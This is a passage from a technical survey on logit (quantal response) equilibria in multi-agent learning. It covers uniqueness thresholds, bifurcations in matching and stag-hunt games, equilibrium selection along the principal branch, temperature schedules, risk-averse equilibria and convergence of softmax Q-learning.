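Sun and colleagues instead take the temperature as given and ask whether agents with that degree of randomness converge. *Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games* (2024) goes further and treats QRE as a model of agents who estimate the values of their actions with noise. It studies very large populations, in which each agent responds to the distribution of the others. It defines separate equilibria for these noisy agents and for agents who value entropy, which matches the earlier distinction between errors of judgement and real bonuses.

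The choice between these views depends on what the equilibrium is for. There is good reason to prefer a logit equilibrium with an estimated temperature when predicting how people will play, but less reason when designing a player for a competitive game. In the test game at τ = 1, an opponent who knows the row player's logit policy can hold the row player to 0.023 per round, while the Nash policy guarantees 0.2. Even against a column player who follows the logit equilibrium, the row player's logit policy earns 0.196, less than the 0.200 from the Nash policy or the 0.218 from always choosing row 2. A designer who expects softmax opponents can therefore do better by using the logit equilibrium to predict their play and then choosing the best reply to it.

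## How many equilibria there are, and which one a falling temperature selects

At a very high temperature, every agent plays almost uniformly whatever the others do, so a game has a single logit equilibrium. At a low temperature, it can have several, each close to a different Nash equilibrium. Designers often start training at a high temperature and lower it gradually. The outcome then depends on when the additional equilibria appear and whether the agents are near them at the time. This does not happen in zero-sum games because their logit equilibrium is unique at every positive temperature, as Ma proves for networks of players.

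### When there is only one equilibrium

A one-step game with n agents has exactly one logit equilibrium if the temperature τ is greater than (n−1)R/2, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs an agent can receive.

We can prove this by comparing two profiles. The distance between an agent's two policies is their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of actions. Let D be the largest such distance over all agents.

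1. Replacing one agent's policy moves at most D of probability between outcomes whose payoffs differ by at most R. This changes another agent's expected payoff from any action by at most RD. Replacing all n−1 other policies changes it by at most (n−1)RD.
2. Suppose a softmax agent plays some set of actions with total probability s. If payoffs change slightly, s changes by s(1−s)/τ times the gap between the average change inside the set and the average change outside it. The factor s(1−s) is at most 1/4, and the gap is at most twice the largest payoff change. So s changes by at most 1/(2τ) times the largest payoff change.
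3. Together, these steps show that the softmax replies to the two profiles are at most (n−1)RD/(2τ) apart.

If τ > (n−1)R/2, this distance is smaller than D, so the map from profiles to softmax replies is a contraction. It has one fixed point, and agents who repeatedly play softmax replies to one another converge to it.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the constant 1/2 in step 2 also holds for any p ≥ 1 when the same ℓp norm measures changes in both payoffs and probabilities. Earlier analyses typically used a constant of 1, which would double the temperature needed here.

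The condition is sufficient but often much stricter than necessary. Suppose ten agents each choose one of two options, and each earns a payoff equal to the fraction of the other nine who chose the same option. Then R = 1, and the condition requires τ > 4.5. But one agent's switch changes another's payoff by only 1/9, so nine switches change it by at most 1, and the same proof gives uniqueness for τ > 0.5. A larger population therefore does not necessarily need a higher temperature for a unique equilibrium.

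### The matching game on either side of its threshold

In the matching game, two agents each score 1 if they choose the same option, A or B. Here n = 2 and R = 1, so the condition is τ > 0.5, which is exact for this game.

If the partner plays A with probability q, A is worth 2q − 1 more than B. Write m for 2q − 1, the partner's lean towards A. The softmax reply then has a lean of tanh(m/2τ). The agents' leans must be equal in equilibrium, since an agent with the larger lean would face a partner with the smaller one and would therefore lean less itself. The equilibria are the solutions of

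m = tanh(m/2τ).

The even split, m = 0, is always a solution. The right-hand side of the equation is a curve with slope 1/(2τ) at zero that flattens in both directions. When τ is at least 0.5, the curve meets the line m only at zero. When τ is lower, the curve is steeper than the line at zero and crosses it again on both sides.

| τ | Probability of A in each equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or above | 0.500 |
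| 0.49 | 0.378, 0.500, 0.622 |
| 0.45 | 0.237, 0.500, 0.763 |
| 0.4 | 0.145, 0.500, 0.855 |
| 0.3 | 0.046, 0.500, 0.954 |

The even split also becomes unstable as τ falls below 0.5. Each softmax reply multiplies a small deviation from the even split by about 1/(2τ), which is 1.25 at τ = 0.4. At that temperature, a small deviation towards A grows until both agents play A with probability 0.855. A change like this in the number or stability of equilibria is called a bifurcation.

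This split into two equally good directions requires perfect symmetry. If matching on A pays 1.1 instead of 1, the equilibrium moves smoothly towards A as the temperature falls, and the probability of playing A is already 0.786 at τ = 0.5. A separate equilibrium near B appears only once τ falls below about 0.437, by which point the agents are playing A with probability 0.87.

### A stag hunt in which cooling leads to the worse outcome

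Two hunters each choose stag or hare. A hunter who chooses stag receives 4 if the other also chooses stag and 0 otherwise, while a hunter who chooses hare always receives 3. Both choosing stag and both choosing hare are Nash equilibria, but each hunter receives more in the stag equilibrium. The game also has a mixed equilibrium in which each hunter chooses stag with probability 0.75.

The general condition guarantees a single logit equilibrium for τ > 2. Only the payoff from stag depends on the partner, which halves the bound to 1. The actual threshold is much lower. If both hunters choose stag with probability p, the equilibrium condition is

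log(p/(1−p)) = (4p − 3)/τ.

No solution lies between 0.5 and 0.75. A softmax agent chooses stag more than half the time only if stag is the better action, and stag is better only if the partner chooses it with probability above 0.75. Solutions above 0.75 exist only when τ is below about 0.279.

| τ | Equilibrium near hare | Unstable equilibrium | Equilibrium near stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.282 | none | none |
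| 1 | 0.059 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | none | none |
| 0.25 | below 0.001 | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | 0.782 | above 0.999 |

Each entry is the probability that a hunter chooses stag. As the temperature falls slowly from a high value, the hunters' probabilities follow the hare column. By the time the stag equilibrium appears, they choose stag only about twice in 100,000 rounds. They settle on hare and earn 3 each, although they could earn 4.

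The start of the path, where the temperature is high, determines which equilibrium it reaches. There the partner chooses stag about half the time, so stag's expected payoff is about 2. The path leads to hare if hare's payoff is above 2 and to stag if it is below 2.

### The principal branch

As τ falls to 0, logit equilibria can converge only to Nash equilibria, but some Nash equilibria are not the limit of any logit equilibria. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. But a softmax agent always chooses A with some probability, which makes A the better choice for its partner. Each agent therefore plays A more than half the time at every positive temperature, so logit equilibria cannot converge to both choosing B.

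If the payoff for both choosing B were slightly above 0, logit equilibria near B would exist at low enough temperatures. *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium* (2019) proves more generally that, for the set of all pairs of a game and one of its equilibria, the logit version is a smooth surface that uniformly approximates the Nash version. Approximating a particular Nash equilibrium may therefore require a small change in the game's payoffs.

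The principal branch is the continuous path of logit equilibria that starts from uniform play at infinite temperature. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (2021) summarises McKelvey and Palfrey's result that in almost all games this path leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium, the limiting logit equilibrium. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games* (Zhang, 2016) extends the result to other smooth choice rules that satisfy regularity conditions. The matching game is an exception. Its symmetry keeps the even split an equilibrium down to zero temperature, and two other paths branch off from it at τ = 0.5.

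In the stag hunt, the branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a game with two agents, two actions and two such pure equilibria, this is the one where the product of the agents' losses from deviating alone is larger. A hunter loses 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium and 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium, so the products are 9 and 1, and the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. Noisy independent learners tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium over the one with higher payoffs, and Garrido-Merchán lists this tendency among the places where the analogy between games and single-agent learning fails.

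Sources disagree on whether the branch always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in such games. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) states that it does and cites Turocy (2005). *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2016) shows that quantal response methods need not select it. A small example supports the latter result even for the logit rule with one shared temperature.

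Suppose two agents want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. If both choose A, agent 1 gets 1.5 and agent 2 gets 1. If both choose B, they get 1 and 2, and if they differ, both get 0. B is risk-dominant, since 1 × 2 is more than 1.5 × 1, and the principal branch leads to B. Multiplying agent 1's payoffs by ten does not change the Nash equilibria, and B is still risk-dominant, because 10 × 2 is more than 15 × 1. But the branch now leads to A. At τ = 5, agents 1 and 2 play A with probabilities 0.613 and 0.492, and at τ = 2 with probabilities 0.918 and 0.593. Agent 1's payoffs are now larger relative to the temperature than agent 2's, so agent 1 shifts towards A first, and agent 2 follows.

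Whether this can happen depends on the sign of each agent's initial preference. If both agents prefer the same option against a partner who splits evenly, as they do in symmetric games like the stag hunt, the branch leads to that option, which is also risk-dominant. If their initial preferences differ, the relative scale of their payoffs also matters. Scale also matters in Zhang and Hofbauer's result for a variant called the logarithmic game, where the limit is the equilibrium with the larger sum of square roots of payoffs. Under that rule, the selected equilibrium in this example would also switch from B to A.

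### Tracing the branch

To follow the branch, a computer can repeatedly lower the temperature slightly and solve for the equilibrium again, starting from the previous solution. This fails where the branch turns back towards higher temperatures, because no nearby solution exists at temperatures just below the turning point. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash* reports Turocy's finding that such turns can occur even in typical games, although none occur beyond a certain point on the branch.

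Homotopy methods handle these turns by treating the temperature as another unknown. They take a short step along the curve's tangent, correct the result until it satisfies the equilibrium equations, and repeat, so the temperature can rise temporarily where the curve turns back. Eibelshäuser and Poensgen's method does this for discounted Markov games, where the unknowns include the policies in every state. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2026) applies path-following to games in tree form. It uses a variant of the logit equations whose path is designed to end at a perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium that is robust to small mistakes by the players.

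Tracing requires much more computation as agents are added, because the payoff table grows exponentially with their number. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* therefore alternates between lowering the temperature and using gradient descent to reduce the agents' incentive to deviate in the game with entropy bonuses. With exact gradients, the basic algorithm provably reaches the limiting logit equilibrium. The practical version estimates the gradients from sampled play.

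Researchers who fit the logit model to observed behaviour must also choose among equilibria. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) restricts each fit to the principal branch and picks the temperature that minimises the KL divergence between the prediction and the data. For two-player games, it continues the branch below τ = 0.05 and includes the zero-temperature limit only if the computed path approaches a separately verified Nash equilibrium.

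All these methods find one equilibrium per game. In the stag hunt, they would correctly follow the branch from uniform play and end at the hare equilibrium, because no continuous path of equilibria connects uniform play to the stag equilibrium when the agents share a temperature.

### Raising the temperature and lowering it again

The final temperature alone may not determine where learners end up. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study this for Q-learners in games with a single state. They assume that each agent updates its Q-values many times between changes of policy, which averages out the sampling noise. In continuous time, the probability x(a) of an action then grows or shrinks at the relative rate

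β[u(a) − average u] − α[log x(a) − average log x],

where both averages are under the agent's current policy. The β term shifts probability to actions that pay more than average, and the α term pulls the policy towards uniform play. The temperature is τ = α/β and can differ between agents. The points where all probabilities are positive and constant are exactly the logit equilibria.

They first prove convergence for potential games, in which one function Φ of the joint action changes by the same amount as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone switches action. In the stag hunt, Φ is 3 if both choose hare, 1 if both choose stag and 0 otherwise. Along every learning path, the agents increase the expected value of Φ plus the sum of each agent's temperature times its entropy, until they reach a set of logit equilibria. The proof also covers weighted potential games, in which each agent's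 payoff changes are a fixed multiple of the changes in Φ.

Raising the temperature can change the outcome because it changes the shape of this modified potential. At low temperatures the potential can have many local peaks, and the learners' starting point determines which one they climb. At high temperatures the entropy terms leave a single peak near uniform play. Leonardos and Piliouras plotted cross-sections of the potential for random two-player games with 4 to 1,000 actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. The cross-sections had several peaks at τ = 0 and one at τ = 0.5, which agrees with the uniqueness condition for two agents.

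If the two hunters start near the stag equilibrium at τ = 0.1 and both temperatures rise slowly, the probability of stag falls to about 0.925 at τ = 0.279. There the stag equilibrium merges with the unstable one and both disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation. The hunters then move to hare. If the temperature returns to 0.1, the stag equilibrium reappears, but they remain at hare and earn 3 instead of 4. This dependence on the history of a parameter is called hysteresis. One hunter can also cause the switch alone if its temperature exceeds about 0.54 while its partner's stays at 0.1.

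Leonardos and Piliouras classify two-agent, two-action games with two pure coordination equilibria by their mixed Nash equilibrium. Here, B denotes the risk-dominant action.

- If both agents play A with probability above 1/2 at the mixed equilibrium, as in the stag hunt, the logit equilibria for all combinations of temperatures form two separate regions. Enough exploration by either agent moves both into the region that contains B. They end at B after exploration stops, whatever their starting point.
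- If one agent plays A with probability above 1/2 and the other with probability at most 1/2, the regions are connected. The agents may then end at either equilibrium, depending on how strongly and when each of them explores.

The experiments compared two schedules. One lowered the temperature linearly from a high value to zero, and the other raised it from a low value to a peak halfway through, then lowered it to zero. In a stag hunt and in a game where both agents preferred the risk-dominant equilibrium, learners reached the risk-dominant equilibrium under every combination of schedules. In the game with payoffs of 1.5 and 1 at A, and 1 and 2 at B, which belongs to the connected class, changing only agent 2's schedule could change the final equilibrium.

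The gains and losses can be arbitrarily large. Leonardos and Piliouras prove this with two games that contain a number M, which can be as large as one likes:

| Own payoff | Game with a large loss | Game with a large gain |
|---|---|---|
| A against A | 2M | 2M |
| A against B | 0 | 1.5 |
| B against A | 2M − 1 | 2M − 1 |
| B against B | 2 | 2 |

In the game with a large loss, an agent that leaves A on its own loses 1 and an agent that leaves B on its own loses 2, so B is risk-dominant. Agents that start near A and explore too much end at B, where they earn 2 instead of 2M. In the game with a gain, an agent that leaves B on its own loses only 0.5, so A is risk-dominant. Agents that start near B and explore enough end at A and earn 2M instead of 2. M does not affect these switches, because an agent's choice depends only on the difference between its own two payoffs. If both agents use the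 same temperature, they leave the initial equilibrium above τ ≈ 0.32 in the first game and τ ≈ 0.16 in the second.

Results were mixed in larger games. In a two-player potential game with ten actions each, Leonardos and Piliouras started learners near each of the 100 pairs of actions and raised and lowered both temperatures. All of them reached the best pair, with a potential of 10. When agent 2 explored less, all of them ended at 9.561, even those that had started near the best pair, so exploration removed the influence of the starting point without guaranteeing the best outcome. In a ten-action coordination game, strong exploration again led to the maximum of 10, but weaker exploration led to an average of 8.559.

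### Revising one agent at a time

Log-linear learning uses the same softmax rule but selects outcomes differently. At each step, one randomly chosen agent revises its action while the others repeat theirs. The revising agent plays a softmax reply to the others' current actions, not to their average behaviour.

In a potential game, the long-run probability of a joint action a is proportional to exp(Φ(a)/τ), the joint softmax of the potential. If two joint actions a and a′ differ only in agent i's action, agent i moves from a to a′ with probability exp(Φ(a′)/τ)/(nZ), where Z sums exp(Φ/τ) over agent i's actions. Z is the same in both directions, so if the joint actions have softmax probabilities, the flow from a to a′ equals the flow back and the probabilities do not change.

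In the matching game at τ = 0.5, log-linear learners therefore match 88.1% of the time in the long run, compared with 50% at the logit equilibrium. They do so without a central controller because each responds to its partner's current action.

As the temperature falls, log-linear learning concentrates on the joint action with the highest potential, which is not always the best one for the agents. In the stag hunt at τ = 0.5, both hunters choose hare 97.7% of the time, because the potential Φ is highest when both choose hare. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that in symmetric two-by-two coordination games, the risk-dominant equilibrium always maximises the potential.

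In a team, the shared payoff is itself a potential, so log-linear learning makes the best outcome the most likely one. Suppose four agents share a payoff of 5 if all choose A, and otherwise a payoff equal to the number who choose B. At a high temperature, the other three all choose A only one time in eight, so the average payoff from choosing B is 0.375 higher. The principal branch therefore leads to all four choosing B, for a payoff of 4. In contrast, under log-linear learning at τ = 0.25, all four choose A about 98% of the time in the long run.

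The agents can take many revisions to reach their long-run behavior. Moving from all B to all A takes about exp(3/τ) revisions on average, or about 160,000 at τ = 0.25, because three agents in turn have to accept a lower team payoff. Lowering the temperature strengthens the long-run preference for the best outcome but also lengthens the wait.

*Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Donmez, Unlu and Sayin, 2023) extends log-linear learning to Markov games with a shared reward. Each agent keeps a Q-value for every state and joint action. When play reaches a state, the agents treat the Q-values there as the payoffs of a one-step game, and one randomly chosen agent revises its last action in that state. In another version, each agent revises independently with a small probability δ. Several agents then sometimes revise at once, so the long-run distribution differs somewhat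 from the joint softmax, but the difference vanishes as δ goes to 0.

The agents then update the Q-value of the joint action they played as in Q-learning, but compute the next state's value from past play in that state. They use either the average over all joint actions played there or only the most frequent one. Using the most frequent joint action reduces the effect of exploration on the estimates.

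The main theorem requires Q-value step sizes, such as 1/((c+1) log(c+1)), that shrink faster than 1/c but have an infinite sum, where c is the number of visits. The Q-values then change slowly enough for play in each state to adjust to them. Every state must also be reachable from every other under every fixed deterministic joint policy. Under these conditions, the Q-values almost surely end within some error e of those of the best joint policy. The estimated joint play then loses at most e(1+γ)/(γ(1−γ)) in value, or about 21e at γ = 0.9.

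This guarantee is stronger than convergence to an arbitrary equilibrium, which can be very poor even for a team. But each agent has to observe all the others' actions and store a table that grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with four actions each need about a million entries per state in each table. An earlier version, *Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (2022), also reaches the team optimum, but the agents have to coordinate on periods during which they keep their Q-values fixed.

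Outside teams, the result holds only in special cases. Even if the rewards in every state form a potential game, the rewards plus future values may not. Donmez and colleagues prove convergence when a single agent controls the transitions and its reward is the potential in every state.

### Uniqueness through risk aversion

Another approach changes the agents' objective so that a general-sum game has only one equilibrium. In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, each agent has an entropy bonus and also guards against its opponent behaving differently from expected. With two agents, agent i chooses π_i to maximise

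min over p of { E[payoff under π_i and p] + D(p, π₋ᵢ) } + τH(π_i),

where p is an imagined policy for the opponent and the penalty D limits how far it can be from the real one. A weaker penalty makes the agent more cautious.

*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) gives conditions for uniqueness that do not depend on the payoffs. It treats the policy each agent imagines for its opponent as the choice of an adversary, which turns the problem into a four-player game. Each agent's payoff table affects only that agent and its own adversary, whose interests are opposed, so the payoffs cancel in the uniqueness proof, as they do in a zero-sum game. The two agent-adversary pairs are then linked only through the penalty, which depends on the opponent's real policy. The equilibrium is unique if the curvature of the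 entropy and penalty terms is strong enough to outweigh this link.

For example, let D be c/2 times the sum of squared differences between the two policies. With two actions per agent, the condition becomes τ > c/8, whatever the payoffs. In the stag hunt at τ = 0.1, this guarantees a unique equilibrium for c below 0.8, but as c falls, the stag equilibrium disappears well before that, between c = 20 and c = 10. At c = 20, a hunter whose partner always chooses stag acts as if the partner did so 90% of the time, and the stag equilibrium survives. At c = 10 the assumed probability is 80%, and risk aversion eliminates the stag equilibrium, leaving only the worse hare equilibrium.

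For discounted Markov games, Zhang and Mazumdar apply this equilibrium to the Q-values in each state and prove that the resulting backup is a contraction. They require the curvature to be at least some α > 0, the penalty to be a metric with Lipschitz constant L, and the discount factor to satisfy

γ ≤ α / (α + 2L(√|A₁| + √|A₂|)).

These assumptions are incompatible. The curvature condition makes the penalty strongly convex, so the distances from two policies to their midpoint add up to less than the distance between them. This violates the triangle inequality, which every metric must satisfy. The proof uses the triangle inequality only to bound how much the penalty changes when the opponent's real policy changes. It can be repaired by assuming directly that the penalty is Lipschitz in that policy, which gives the same bound.

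Even then, γ must be small. If the penalty is zero when the two policies agree, strong convexity makes the penalty at least α between two deterministic policies that choose different actions, since these are √2 apart. L is therefore at least α/√2, which limits γ to at most 0.2 with two actions per agent, and to less with more actions. The paper's abstract claims convergence for all general-sum Markov games, but the theorem covers only agents that discount the future heavily.

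*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed number of steps H instead of discounting and assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, so the number of states can be very large. Its algorithm computes a risk-averse equilibrium in each state it visits and adds a bonus to the Q-values of actions about which it has little data. The paper bounds the total gain from deviating over K episodes, measured in the game with risk aversion and entropy bonuses. The bound grows like √(Kd³H³) times the range of values H(1 + τ log|A|), so it increases with the temperature τ. Errors in solving for equilibria or estimating risk add a term proportional to K, which does not average out over more episodes.

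Gonzales and colleagues also state that the equilibrium is unique and changes smoothly with the estimated payoffs if the entropy and penalty terms are strongly convex. These conditions are too weak, because the stag hunt with τ = 0.1 and c = 20 satisfies them but has equilibria near both stag and hare. Uniqueness requires a condition on how the two terms compare, such as the one that Zhang and Mazumdar give.

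Their experiments compare the algorithm with a version without risk aversion and a method that computes Nash equilibria. In a stag hunt on a 9 × 9 grid, an agent that hunted hare received 2 whatever its partner did, while an agent that hunted stag received 4 if its partner did too and 0 otherwise. The most risk-averse agents settled on hare, with a team return near 20, and the least risk-averse settled on stag, with a return near 60. Neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, because stag and hare both have an expected reward of 2 against a partner that chooses each half the time, so a little risk aversion can decide which equilibrium the agents reach. When their partner sometimes switched to a fixed action, the agents that had settled on hare lost little reward, while those that had settled on stag lost much more.

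The other test was Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen. When the partner took a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return. The Nash agents, the agents without risk aversion and the less risk-averse agents all kept under 40%. When Gonzales and colleagues paired agents that had trained separately, the risk-averse ones did at least as well as their Nash partners in nearly all pairings. Agents with only entropy bonuses did about as well as Nash agents, which suggests that risk aversion made the agents robust to new partners.

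## Whether independent learners reach the equilibrium

Agents that start at a logit equilibrium stay there, but whether agents that start elsewhere reach one depends on the game, the temperature and the learning rule. The clearest answers come from a simplified model of softmax Q-learning with very small updates and no noise.

### From Q-updates to a differential equation

Suppose several agents play a one-step game repeatedly. After each round, every agent moves its estimate for each action towards that action's expected payoff u(a) against the others' current policies:

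Q(a) ← (1 − α)Q(a) + αu(a),

where the step size α lies between 0 and 1. The agent then plays the softmax of Q, which gives action a the probability x(a). Pick one action r as a reference and let z(a) = log(x(a)/x(r)). Under the softmax, z(a) equals (Q(a) − Q(r))/τ, so the update becomes

z(a) ← z(a) + (α/τ)[D(a) − τz(a)],

where D(a) = u(a) − u(r) is the payoff advantage of a over r. If α is tiny, z changes almost continuously. Counting τ/α updates as one unit of time gives

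dz/dt = D(z) − τz.

D depends on z because each agent's payoffs depend on the other agents' policies. At a rest point, z = D/τ, so x(a)/x(r) = exp(D(a)/τ) and every agent plays its softmax reply. The rest points are therefore exactly the logit equilibria.

Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, derive the same equation for the probabilities themselves:

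(1/x(a)) dx(a)/dt = [u(a) − average u] − τ[log x(a) − average log x].

This is the equation of Leonardos and Piliouras given earlier, except for the unit of time. The first bracket alone gives the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which a type spreads if its fitness is above average. The second bracket comes from the entropy bonus.

In the log-ratio form, the temperature term −τz pulls every log-ratio back towards zero, more strongly the more an agent favours one action. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, describe this as forgetting. At τ = 0, z adds up every payoff advantage the action has ever had. At a positive temperature, an advantage from t time units ago has weight e^(−τt), so an agent keeps a strong preference only while the action continues to have the higher payoff. The log-ratios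 also stay bounded, because if payoffs span a range R, D is never larger than R in size and z ends up between −R/τ and R/τ.

### What the equation leaves out

Real learners take steps of finite size. In the differential equation for matching pennies with payoffs of 0 and 1, the agents spiral into the even split at every positive temperature. With finite steps, each update multiplies a small deviation from the even split by √((1 − α)² + (α/2τ)²), which is below 1 only if

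α < 8τ²/(1 + 4τ²).

The limit is 0.077 at τ = 0.1 and 0.0008 at τ = 0.01. Agents with larger steps spiral outwards and keep circling.

Learners also need small steps at low temperatures because of sampling noise. Suppose a learner estimates the values of two equally good actions from separate samples that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. With a step size of α = 0.1, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.16. At a temperature of τ = 0.1, fluctuations of one standard deviation either way move the probability of an action between about 0.17 and 0.83. With α = 0.001, the range is 0.46 to 0.54.

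Ordinary Q-learning updates only the action that the agent plays. On average, Q(a) then changes by αx(a)[u(a) − Q(a)], so the estimate for an action with probability 0.01 adjusts a hundred times more slowly than in the equation. The rest points stay the same, but the path towards them changes. Dividing the step size by x(a) corrects for this, although it can make the steps for rare actions very large.

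A fourth difference arises when agents learn from stored, and therefore outdated, data. In matching pennies with τ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the agents take about 130 updates to circle the even split once. If each agent responds to its opponent's policy from five updates earlier, the lag cancels the damping and the agents never settle. Replay buffers often hold many thousands of past steps.

### Zero-sum games

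In a two-player zero-sum game, the differential equation converges from every starting point with positive probabilities, at any τ > 0. To prove this, let x* be the logit equilibrium and let K be the sum over agents of KL(x*_i‖x_i). Differentiating K along a learning path gives

dK/dt = S − τ Σ [KL(x*_i‖x_i) + KL(x_i‖x*_i)],

where S = Σ [x_i(a) − x*_i(a)] · [u_i(a; x) − u_i(a; x*)], summed over all agents and actions. S is positive when the agents' moves away from equilibrium raise the payoffs of the actions they moved towards, so that the moves reinforce each other.

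In a two-player zero-sum game, the two agents' parts of S cancel, so S is zero. K then falls at a rate of at least τK, so it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−τt). At τ = 0, the KL distance K stays constant and the agents circle the equilibrium forever.

The same cancellation works in networks where each pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game. In 2021, Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove proved convergence for the larger class of networks in which only the total of all payoffs must be zero.

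This result does not extend to every zero-sum game with three or more players. For example, suppose a third player joins the matching game, has only one action, and pays the other two their winnings. The payoffs then sum to zero, but the first two agents still face the matching game, with three logit equilibria below τ = 0.5. The network theorem does not apply because the third player's payoff depends on whether the other two match, so it is not a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games.

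### Potential games

In a potential game, as Leonardos and Piliouras proved, learning raises F, the expected potential plus τ times the sum of the agents' entropies, until the agents reach logit equilibria. To see why, write g_i(a) = u_i(a) − τ log x_i(a). The differential equation changes x_i(a) at the rate x_i(a)[g_i(a) − average g_i]. The slope of F with respect to x_i(a) equals g_i(a), up to a term that is the same for all of agent i's actions. Multiplying the two and adding up gives

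dF/dt = Σ (variance of g_i under agent i's policy).

A variance is never negative, so F never falls. It stops rising only when each agent's g_i is the same for all its actions, which is the condition for a logit equilibrium. A cycle would bring F back to an earlier value, so the agents cannot cycle. They may still reach different equilibria from different starting points, as in the matching game when τ is below 0.5.

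*Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extends both classes of result to very large populations whose members start with different policies. Each member plays a softmax over its average regrets, where an action's regret is how much better it would have done than the member's own policy. Members of one population face the same average opponents, so new experience pushes the log-ratios of their action probabilities in the same direction, and initial differences fade in proportion to 1/t. Once the differences are gone, the policies follow the same differential equation as softmax Q-learning. The paper proves that they converge to a unique logit equilibrium in weighted zero-sum networks and to a connected set of equilibria in weighted potential networks. In simulations with several equilibria, the initial diversity seemed to influence which one the populations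 reached.

### Two players with two actions each

With two agents and two actions each, one log-ratio per agent describes the whole system, so learning follows a path in a plane. Each agent's payoff advantage depends only on the other agent's policy, so the motion has divergence −2τ everywhere, and any small patch of starting points shrinks in area at the rate 2τ.

This rules out cycles, by an argument known as Bendixson's criterion. A closed path would enclose a region that no trajectory can enter or leave, so the region's area would have to stay constant, but it must also shrink. Since the log-ratios are also bounded, a standard theorem on motion in the plane implies that, whatever the payoffs, the agents converge to a logit equilibrium if the game has finitely many.

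In higher dimensions, a volume can shrink to zero while the points in it keep moving, for example by collapsing onto a loop. Adding a third agent or a third action makes this possible.

### Three agents who chase one another

*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023) simulates a game in which three agents form a ring and each is rewarded for choosing a different action from the agent before it. An agent earns 1 for choosing the first action when its predecessor chooses the second, 2 for the reverse and 0 for a match. With three agents and two actions, at least one agent always matches its predecessor and would earn more by switching. Its switch then changes the next agent's payoffs, and so on around the ring.

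The game has a single logit equilibrium at every temperature. Each agent's probability of playing the first action falls as its predecessor's rises. Composing the three agents' responses therefore gives a decreasing function, which can have only one fixed point.

Even when the equilibrium is unique, the learners may not converge to it. Geng and colleagues prove that nearby policies converge to the equilibrium exponentially if and only if every eigenvalue of J has a real part below τ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of D with respect to z at the equilibrium. In the ring, the largest real part is 1.5p(1 − p), where p is the equilibrium probability of the first action. Setting this equal to τ and solving with the equilibrium equation gives a threshold of τ ≈ 0.36, where p = 0.39. Below that temperature, policies from almost every starting point keep moving forever. In Hussain and colleagues'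 plots, policies likewise loop near the edge of the policy space at low temperatures and converge from every plotted starting point at higher ones.

The second three-agent game has the same ring structure but larger payoffs. An agent earns 1 for a match on the first action, 0 for a match on the second, and 7 or 8.5 for a mismatch. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.81.

### Enough exploration for any game

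A high enough temperature makes learning converge in every game. Sun and colleagues prove this for an update identical to the Q-learning rule above, with exact payoffs and finite steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap to the logit equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per update once τ exceeds twice the agents' total number of actions. For three agents with 3, 4 and 5 actions, this requires τ > 24. At τ = 24, an agent's most likely action is at most about 4% more likely than its least likely one, so the theorem covers only nearly uniform play.

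The contraction argument behind the earlier uniqueness condition guarantees that the same rule converges at much lower temperatures. Changing all Q-values by at most ε changes the expected payoffs by at most (n − 1)Rε/(2τ). If τ > (n − 1)R/2, each update therefore brings any two sets of Q-values closer together, for every step size up to 1. For Sun and colleagues' three agents, the condition becomes τ > 1 instead of τ > 24. In their experiment with random rewards, the learners did not converge when the temperature was zero or negligible. The gap closed unevenly at intermediate temperatures and fell steadily at high ones.

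Sanders, Farmer and Galla had warned in 2018 that chaotic learning becomes more common as the number of players grows. In their model, every player's payoff depends on everyone else's action. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, ask what happens if each agent interacts only with its neighbours in a network and adds up the payoffs from the separate two-player games. They prove convergence to a unique logit equilibrium if

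τ > ½σm,

where m is the largest number of neighbours any agent has. The number σ measures how far the games are from zero-sum. For neighbours with payoff matrices A and B, it is the largest factor by which the matrix A + Bᵀ can stretch a vector, and it is zero if the game is zero-sum.

The condition follows from the equation for dK/dt. Outside zero-sum games S can be positive, but it is at most ½σm times the squared distance from the equilibrium. The entropy term subtracts at least τ times that squared distance, so K falls whenever τ > ½σm. This bound on the entropy term can be doubled to 2τ times the squared distance, because the changes in an agent's action probabilities must add up to zero. The condition τ > ¼σm is therefore sufficient. In the two-agent matching game, σ = 2 and m = 1, so this sharper condition gives the exact threshold of 0.5. For the two three-agent rings it gives 1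 and 4.33, which are still more than twice the actual thresholds.

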